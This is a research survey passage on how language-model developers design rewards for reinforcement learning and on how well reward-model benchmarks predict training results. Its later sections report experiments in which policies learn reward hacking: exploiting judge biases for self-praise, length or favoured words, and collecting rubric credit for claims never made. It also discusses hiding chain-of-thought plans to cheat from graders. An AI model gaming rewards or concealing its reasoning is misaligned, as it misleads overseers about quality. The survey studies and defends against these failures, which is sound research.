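Moonshot used several kinds of checker for the tasks it could verify:

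- **Instructions:** A program checks constraints such as length, while a language model judges the ones that need interpretation. An extra check looks for responses that claim to have followed an instruction but have not.
- **Code:** Test suites check competition problems and fixes to real software issues from GitHub.
- **Faithfulness:** A trained judge looks for sentences that make factual claims without support in the material the model was given.
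- **Safety:** One model writes prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, the model under test answers them, and a judge with a task-specific rubric decides whether the attack succeeded.

For mathematics, science and logic, Moonshot chose problems of moderate difficulty to avoid groups of responses that are all correct or all incorrect. Its algorithm leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the only correct response in a group of four gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +1.73.

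For writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares its own responses in pairs. Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, explains that a second instance of the model judges them using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover qualities Moonshot wants in general, such as clarity and relevance. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and one of them forbids opening with praise for the user's question. People wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

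Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the judge weighs the criteria itself. Moonshot therefore cannot calculate in advance how much each criterion will count, which is also the case when a judge gives a single rating for a whole rubric.

Moonshot first trained the judge on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the judge with new responses to verifiable tasks. For example, when the policy writes two solutions to a maths problem, a program can check which is correct, and Moonshot can train the judge on the result.

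Moonshot expects this to improve the judge's verdicts on subjective tasks as well. That seems plausible for research reports, where finding errors in reasoning is useful, but less so for poems, because knowing which proof is correct doesn't help much in judging which poetic image is better.

### What Kimi K2.5 added

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor that also processes images and video. Moonshot still uses rules to score the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, but it now uses generative reward models for much more than conversation. These models judge coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished items such as documents, on qualities including helpfulness, level of detail and appearance.

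In these settings, the judges' scores supplement the verified ones. For example, a coding agent might get credit for passing the tests and more for explaining the fix clearly. Moonshot's description leaves out the weights and whether an agent whose code fails can still earn credit for its explanation.

Moonshot uses several rubrics suited to different situations to reduce reward hacking and avoid fitting the policy to a single preference. The description of the rewards doesn't include an experiment testing whether this works.

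Many of the image tasks have rewards that give partial credit. When the model draws a box around an object, the reward uses the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 60, this ratio is 60/140, or about 0.43. For counting, the reward depends on how far the answer is from the correct number.

Moonshot bases its reward for reading text in an image on the number of characters that would have to change to correct the output, relative to the length of the text. This gives the policy a more detailed signal than right or wrong, but not every character matters equally. Reading "invoice 1043" as "invoice 1048" gets only one of twelve characters wrong but identifies the wrong invoice.

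### A token limit that switches on and off

When training Kimi K2, Moonshot set a fixed token limit for each type of task and penalized responses that exceeded it. Moonshot later found that models trained under rigid limits often could not make good use of extra tokens. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between two phases of training.

In the unrestricted phase, a correct response earns its normal reward at any length up to the maximum. In the limited phase, the reward is:

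reward = correctness, if the group's accuracy is below λ or the response is within the token limit; otherwise 0

The threshold λ exempts hard problems from the limit until the policy usually solves them. GDPO's gated length reward had the same purpose, but it depended on whether each individual response was correct.

Suppose λ is 0.7, the limit is 2,000 tokens, and the policy writes four responses to a problem:

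| Response | Reward in the limited phase | Reward in the unrestricted phase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 1,900 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group's accuracy is 0.75, so the limit applies. If the two phases are equally long, the average rewards equal those under a fixed rule that gives a long correct response half credit. Unlike that rule, Toggle regularly trains the model without penalizing long reasoning.

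Moonshot sets the length limit for each problem from the lengths of correct responses at the start of training, and then leaves it unchanged. This prevents the standard for conciseness from becoming stricter as responses get shorter, as it did in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

Toggle is one of the few parts of these reward systems for which developers report a test. It cut Kimi K2 Thinking's output tokens by 25–30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Training with Toggle on only mathematics and programming also shortened responses to general science and knowledge questions, though scores fell slightly. The test shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the alternation contributes, because it doesn't include a model trained under a constant limit.

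*Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort across general, agent and coding tasks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot says changes to the architecture, training and data made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. The model's better results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the rewards alone.

### Qwen, GLM and Nemotron

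Other developers have kept scalar reward models for some tasks. Alibaba used three kinds of reward for Qwen3 (2025). Rules scored responses to tasks with clear requirements. When a reference answer was available, an older Qwen model compared the response with it, which avoids rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. A scalar model trained on human preferences scored responses to open-ended requests without a reference answer.

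For GLM-4.5 (2025), Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also combined feedback from rules, from a reward model trained on human preferences, and from language models.

NVIDIA put more emphasis on the number of different tasks, training Nemotron 3 Super (2026) with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets. The variety of tasks makes it harder for one type of problem to dominate training, but the number of verifiers does not show how accurate each one is.

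### Where these designs come from

Meta used two scalar reward models for Llama 2 (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it was hard for a single model to score both well. Meta trained the reward models on more than a million human comparisons. For each response, a rule selected which of the two scores to use as the reward.

Anthropic reduced the need for human labels with Constitutional AI (2022). A model first criticised and revised its own responses according to a list of written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions. A language model then used the principles to choose the less harmful of two responses. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. The language model's written reasoning affected the reward only through its choices.

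When Anthropic's judge model reasoned before giving its verdict, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the trained policy behaved better.

For its rule-based rewards (2024), OpenAI split safety into short statements that a language model could check, such as "the refusal contains an apology" or "the refusal judges the user". OpenAI then added a weighted sum of the model's probabilities for these statements to the score from a helpfulness reward model. This is very close to a modern rubric, except that the statements applied to whole categories of request rather than to one prompt.

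OpenAI compared a policy trained with rule-based rewards to one trained on human feedback about safety. The first scored 97.1 and the second 91.7 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals.

| Model | Date | Tasks | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Chat | Separate scalar models for helpfulness and safety |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Clear requirements | Rules |
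| | | Reference answer available | Language model compares response and reference |
| | | Open-ended requests | Scalar model |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | General requests | Rules, human-preference model and language-model judge |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Maths, code, checkable instructions | Mainly programs and tests |
| | | Writing, open questions | Its own pairwise verdicts, guided by rubrics |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Reasoning and agent tasks | Rules, token limits and generative judges |
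| | | General requests | Generative judges |
| | | Images | Mostly partial credit from programs |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Many task types | 21 verifiers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Easy to verify | Rules and test cases |
| | | Hard to verify | Its own judgements, guided by rubrics |

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The three largest closed developers publish much less about their rewards. The documents released with their models mostly cover capabilities and safety tests. These developers mention reinforcement learning but, unlike Moonshot, don't usually specify which rewards they use for which tasks.

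Google said it trained Gemini 2.5 (2025) with both verifiable rewards and generative rewards from models, but it didn't describe the judge models or how it combined the scores. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The principles are public, but outsiders can't tell how much weight those rankings carry relative to other rewards, such as those for passing tests.

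OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a grader saw a model's written plan to cheat on a test, it might lower the reward, and the model could learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Grading only the answer gives the model no direct reason to hide its reasoning, so developers have a better chance of noticing such a plan.

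Training can still change the policy's reasoning even if the grader does not see it. If the update applies to the whole output, a high score for the answer also makes the reasoning that led to it more probable. In its statement, OpenAI also does not specify what the graders reward or how it combines their scores. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe judges that evaluate a policy's trajectories (the records of its whole attempts at a task), but do not specify whether those judges read its private reasoning.

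## Do more accurate reward models produce better language models?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test items on which it ranks the right response first. Accuracy is easy to measure because it needs only labelled responses. Testing the reward model in training takes far more work, because developers must train a policy with it and then evaluate that policy. Accuracy is useful for choosing a reward model only if it predicts how well the resulting policy performs.

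### What the benchmarks measure

Each item in RewardBench, the oldest of the common benchmarks, pairs a better response with a worse one, so guessing scores 50%. Strong models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *RewardBench 2* by giving each prompt one right response and three wrong ones. One of the benchmark's six subject areas tests precise instruction following. Each item there adds an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" to a user's request, and only one response obeys it. Guessing scores 25%, and a reward model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the right response above each wrong one would get 0.9³, or about 73%, of the items right. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

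Another subject area covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 1 and "pink" 0.5. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to say "red". The benchmark also checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones.

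RM-Bench tests whether a reward model is swayed by style. It has plainer and more elaborate versions of each response, and its hard set pairs correct but plain responses with wrong but elaborate ones. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Guessing scores 50% on both benchmarks.

### Rankings depend on the test

In the STEP-GRM paper, Chen and colleagues compared their judge with other reward models on two of these benchmarks. This is a selection from their results:

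| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 90.2 | 68.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Generative | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| JudgeLRM, 8 billion parameters | Generative | 82.2 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | Generative | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |

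The Skywork model scores 6.6 points higher than STEP-GRM on RewardBench but 8.4 points lower on RM-Bench. In the full results, five of the six scalar models beat every generative model on RewardBench, while nine of the ten trained generative models beat every scalar model on RM-Bench.

Skywork's scores on related subjects are even further apart. It scored 96.1% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, but only 54.7% on maths and 53.2% on code in RM-Bench, both barely better than guessing. Part of its RewardBench score probably comes from cues that RM-Bench controls for.

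Xue and colleagues list RM-Bench results that suggest style is one of those cues. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 89.0% on the easy pairs, where the right response has the more elaborate style, and 46.6% on the hard ones. Six of the twelve scalar models listed scored below 50% on the hard pairs, so they preferred the wrong response more often than the right one. The 14-billion-parameter E-GRM judge scored 82.9% on the easy pairs and 68.5% on the hard ones.

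Scalar models do not have to be this sensitive to style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a newer scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 93.7% on RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. It beats STEP-GRM's larger judge, which also has 8 billion parameters and comes from the Qwen3 family, on both benchmarks they share. Chen and colleagues left the Skywork model out of their comparison, which therefore overstates how well generative models do on RM-Bench relative to the best scalar models.

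Another model from the same Skywork series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, the highest in the results that Malik and colleagues published. LMUnit, a language-model judge with 72 billion parameters, came second with 82.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini did better than the Skywork model on maths (89.8% to 77.6%) but worse on spotting off-topic responses (80.5% to 98.4%). These results date from 2025 and do not include the general-purpose models released since.

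### Choosing a response and training on a reward

Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N selection. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar link between its scores and the gains from best-of-N selection in maths and code.

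Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N selection closely resembles the benchmark, since both consist of picking a response from a fixed set. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with PPO using each of 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may have hidden some differences in how easy the reward models were to use.

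The model from which the reward model was trained mattered more. Some of the most accurate reward models started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model instead of a Tülu model, and they often failed to improve the policy, even though Tülu 3 and Meta's model share the same pretrained base. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy rather than download the model itself.

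### A test with human votes

Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, is the benchmark on which a scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM. Its developers tested reward models by letting people vote on the policies they produced. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took nine reward models with good reputations and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
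2. Each reward model scored the responses. Its favourite became the better response in a training pair, and a lower-ranked one became the worse.
3. DPO trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the policies and three untrained Llama models.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
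|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The margin of error is about 10 points either way. The best policy leads the starting policy by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the RewardBench leader in the STEP-GRM comparison. The largest reward model came last, and the smaller InternLM2 model did better than the larger InternLM2 model.

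Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on PPE's own human preference pairs was a much better predictor, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final votes. A reward model's results on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

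The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers compared many measures across many kinds of prompt, and with only nine reward models, some measures would correlate strongly by chance. The preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so PPE may be better at predicting what that site's visitors like than at predicting quality elsewhere. The policies were also trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs, so they could not drift towards new responses that the reward models would misjudge, as policies can in PPO or GRPO.

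### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the size of an update to the language model also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore still be a poor choice for training.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, from W, the worst, to Z, the best. One reward model ranks all four correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Another wrongly puts W above X, so it gets only five of the six possible pairs right, but it clearly separates the good responses from the bad:

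| Response | Accurate reward | Advantage | Less accurate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | −0.015 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| X | 0.51 | −0.005 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Y | 0.52 | +0.005 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Z | 0.53 | +0.015 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The advantages here are the rewards minus their average. The second reward model pushes the policy towards Z about 33 times as hard as the first. It also ranks W and X in the wrong order, but this does little harm, since training makes both of them less probable.

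Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the rewards across responses that the policy is likely to generate. They prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it becomes ten times as long if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. It applies to improvement in both the true reward and the reward used in training.

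Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove much of the difference in this example but also magnify any noise in the small gaps. Z would get an advantage of 1.34 from the first reward model and 1.10 from the second. The argument applies most directly to algorithms that skip this division, such as RLOO, which the researchers used in their main experiments, and the algorithm Moonshot used for Kimi K2. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group.

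### Seven rewards for one policy

The experiments needed a known true reward, so the researchers used ArmoRM's score as a stand-in for human preference. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its scores in the same order but closer together. Then they used each of these rewards, and the original ArmoRM, to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

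| Reward | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training with ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,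 at 0.94.

These figures come from only seven rewards, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but uninformative, which helps explain the negative correlation for accuracy. They also found that accuracy matters more in long runs. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall because of reward hacking.

A further problem with benchmarks is that they would measure a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses, which can differ from its accuracy on the policy's own. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate on responses of that kind but the least accurate on the policy's. Reward models with this pattern tended to be poor for training and to cause reward hacking. This could also be why the Llama-based reward models did so badly with a Tülu policy.

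In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but that increase did not carry over to the true reward. A developer needs both accuracy and separation, and a public leaderboard cannot measure separation without specifying the policy to be trained.

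### What later experiments found

Some of the same researchers ran a larger test a year later in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). They trained each of four policies with 13 reward models, three times per combination, again using ArmoRM as the main stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They saw similar trends with another dataset, with a different reward model as the stand-in, and with a GPT model judging the policies.

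Their explanation is that some errors do no damage and a few help. Take a policy that writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplified setting that the researchers analysed, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage:

- Excellent: 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014
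- Mediocre: 0.30 × 1.24 ≈ 0.372

The mediocre response is reinforced about 26 times as strongly as the excellent one, so the policy converges on it and may take a very long time to move away. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, only the excellent one would become more likely, and the policy would learn faster because of the error.

This matters in practice for rewards that add up several criteria. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. The model could learn both if it was rewarded only when its response followed both. With some pairs of instructions, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

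The researchers also tried a looser measure of accuracy. It ignores a misranking if every response that should have lost still scores below the policy's average reward, because training would not make those responses more probable. This measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Two other papers from 2026 report the same mismatch for generative judges. In *R-Align*, the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable scores on three benchmarks, and each supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

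*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the most accurate checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter judge was not the best one for training a policy. The paper also compared judges before and after they had been trained to judge. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy rewarded by the trained judge reached the higher peak rating, 803, but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy rewarded by the untrained judge. When the judges answered immediately, the trained judge's policy was rated higher throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

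*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are much more closely linked to the results of both best-of-N selection and PPO than other benchmarks' scores are. Independent researchers would need to confirm this with other policies.

The experiments support using accuracy to rule out bad reward models and to choose one for best-of-N selection. Among decent reward models, accuracy is a weak predictor of which will train the best policy. A short trial run with the actual policy would be a better guide.

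### What a fair comparison of generative and scalar rewards needs

Because accuracy is only weakly linked to training results, accuracy tables also provide limited evidence about generative rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models were more accurate at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved far more with size. The comparison used published scalar models, so their training data may explain part of the pattern. *RightDiff* (2026) also uses published scalar models as baselines.

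The generative and scalar reward models should start from the same base model and learn from the same preferences. If the generative model also learns from written critiques, the scalar model should be able to use them too, as it can in the critique-then-score design.

A comparison between scalar reward models and generative judges should give both the same amount of compute. To score a prompt and response that total 1,000 tokens, a scalar model processes only those tokens. A judge of the same size that also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning processes about twice as many, and one that writes eight such chains of reasoning and takes a vote processes about nine times as many, even if it reads the text only once. With equal compute, the scalar side could use a larger model, average the scores of several models, or score more responses per prompt.

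The judge that evaluates the policies should not also have supplied the rewards or labelled the reward models' training data. Otherwise, a policy can score well by matching the judge's biases.

Human raters should compare the finished policies without knowing which is which. Detecting small differences takes many votes. With 2,400 votes between two policies, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. Length and formatting can also sway raters, so the results should include a version adjusted for style, as Frick and colleagues' results did.

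The most relevant published comparisons each meet some of these conditions:

| Comparison | Training data | Equal cost? | Who judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM and a scalar model | Compatible data, same base model | No | No policies trained |
| RRC's generative and scalar models | Same preferences, with written explanations for the generative model only | No | Language models, and tests with known answers |
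| STEP-GRM and a Skywork scalar model | Different | No | Language models |
| PPE's nine reward models | Different, and no generative models | Not applicable | People |

None of them meets all four. Wang and colleagues' RRC experiment, in which most of the generative model's lead disappeared in training, comes closest. Repeating it with a scalar model given the same computing budget as the ranking-based rewards, and with blind human votes on the resulting policies, would show how much of RRC's gain comes from written judgement itself.

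## How do these rewards fail, and what reduces the failures?

A reward that works well at the start of training may stop working as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They trained a policy on one reward model and used another as the "gold" standard to score it. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising for the first model beyond a certain point lowers the policy's gold score. Recent experiments have found the same pattern with rubrics and language-model judges.

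### Rising rewards and falling quality

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a second run, on science rubrics, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

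Greater strictness alone would lower a judge's scores throughout, but it would not make them fall while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed with the policy's style, but the responses also suggest a real decline. Late in training, they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop for Qwen3-4B trained on medical prompts with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 under the benchmark's prompt-specific rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 under a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses both times, so the difference comes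 from the criteria.

When given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case. One criterion is that the response should not bury the referral in text.

### Judges that favour length, style or familiar writing

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score when a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

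The policy began to exploit a shortcut sooner if good responses already tended to contain it. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116 and self-praise at step 478. Early in training, successful responses contained the favoured words slightly more often than failed ones did, but contained self-praise less often.

The bias also made the policy perform worse. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard did not detect similar damage in the instruction-following runs, where the self-praising policy scored higher than the one trained without a bonus (10.5 against 8.5) despite following instructions less well (23.7 against 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard shares some of these preferences. Because the bonus was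 artificial, the experiment shows how policies exploit biases but not how often natural biases do this much harm.

Longer answers are the most visible symptom of such training. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote four times as much as the untrained model. Yet halving the response limit, which made answers 42% shorter, raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. The policy earned points by writing more, but shorter answers could still earn points for the wrong things. A stronger drift penalty restored the score only when it nearly stopped the policy from learning.

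A judge may also give higher scores to text from its own model family. GRPO cancels any bonus that a whole group shares, so this bias matters only if some responses in a group resemble the judge's writing more than others, or if the judge later compares the policy with a different model.

Evaluation can also understate a loss when its judge is related to the one used in training. In the same medical experiment, a judge from the training judge's family measured a smaller loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, up from about a quarter before training. Evaluating with a judge from another family is an easy precaution, though the two families can still share a bias toward long or tidy answers.

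### Credit for claims the response never made

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the individual rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

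With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's newly earned credit was wrong, according to the panel. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the response with stating something it hadn't stated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. In the example of the feverish child, a judge might credit a response with giving the correct dose when the response only tells the parent to follow the label.

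The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Using a stronger judge therefore prevents most of these errors, though it costs much more to run.

### Robust rubric rewards

Another defence is to give the judge fewer decisions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images:

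1. Frontier models write a rubric for each question, labelling each criterion essential or additional and noting whether a program can check it.
2. For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value, such as a time or a position, out of the response. A program compares it with the correct value, which the language model never sees.
3. For any other criterion, the language model acts as a judge and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing the response with a reference text. It never sees the image.
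4. A program spreads out the scores within each group and adds them up, with a gate that withholds the reward if the response fails an essential criterion.

The language model sees so little because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. Yu and colleagues tested this with faulty responses and measured how often each set-up gave undeserved credit:

| Set-up | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
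|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Language model also sees the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Language model also sees the correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, all four set-ups were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the differences. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses written to fool it.

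The researchers then compared policies trained on these rewards with policies trained only on final answers checked by a program. The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Final answers only | Robust rubric rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

The best policy improved on the starting model by 4.7 points, but checking only final answers gave gains of up to 3.9 points. Yu and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which may overstate the gains from both methods. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the checks from that of the extra information in the rubrics, which frontier models wrote. The method requires these rubrics and a judge trained on about 18,000 examples.

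Spreading out the scores can also make the gate harsh. If three responses score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 for copying a text, the method turns these scores into 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This helps to separate responses that differ by small errors, but the gate allows only one partly met essential criterion, so a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria could earn nothing.

### What the rubric leaves out

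A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a starting model with the medical policy trained from it using the stronger judge. Frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

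The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should include, and under 9% went to correctness checks and things to avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it could mislead. Over training, the share of "include" criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test rubrics with a different balance.

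One suggested remedy is to add criteria for specific faults and update rubrics during training. Someone has to notice each fault first, and every update takes more work. *RubricArmor* describes a method for repairing rubrics before training begins, so it doesn't address faults that appear only after a policy has adapted to the rubrics.

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called rubric dropout, which needs no new criteria. At each step, a program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. With half of the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping similar criteria together helped further.

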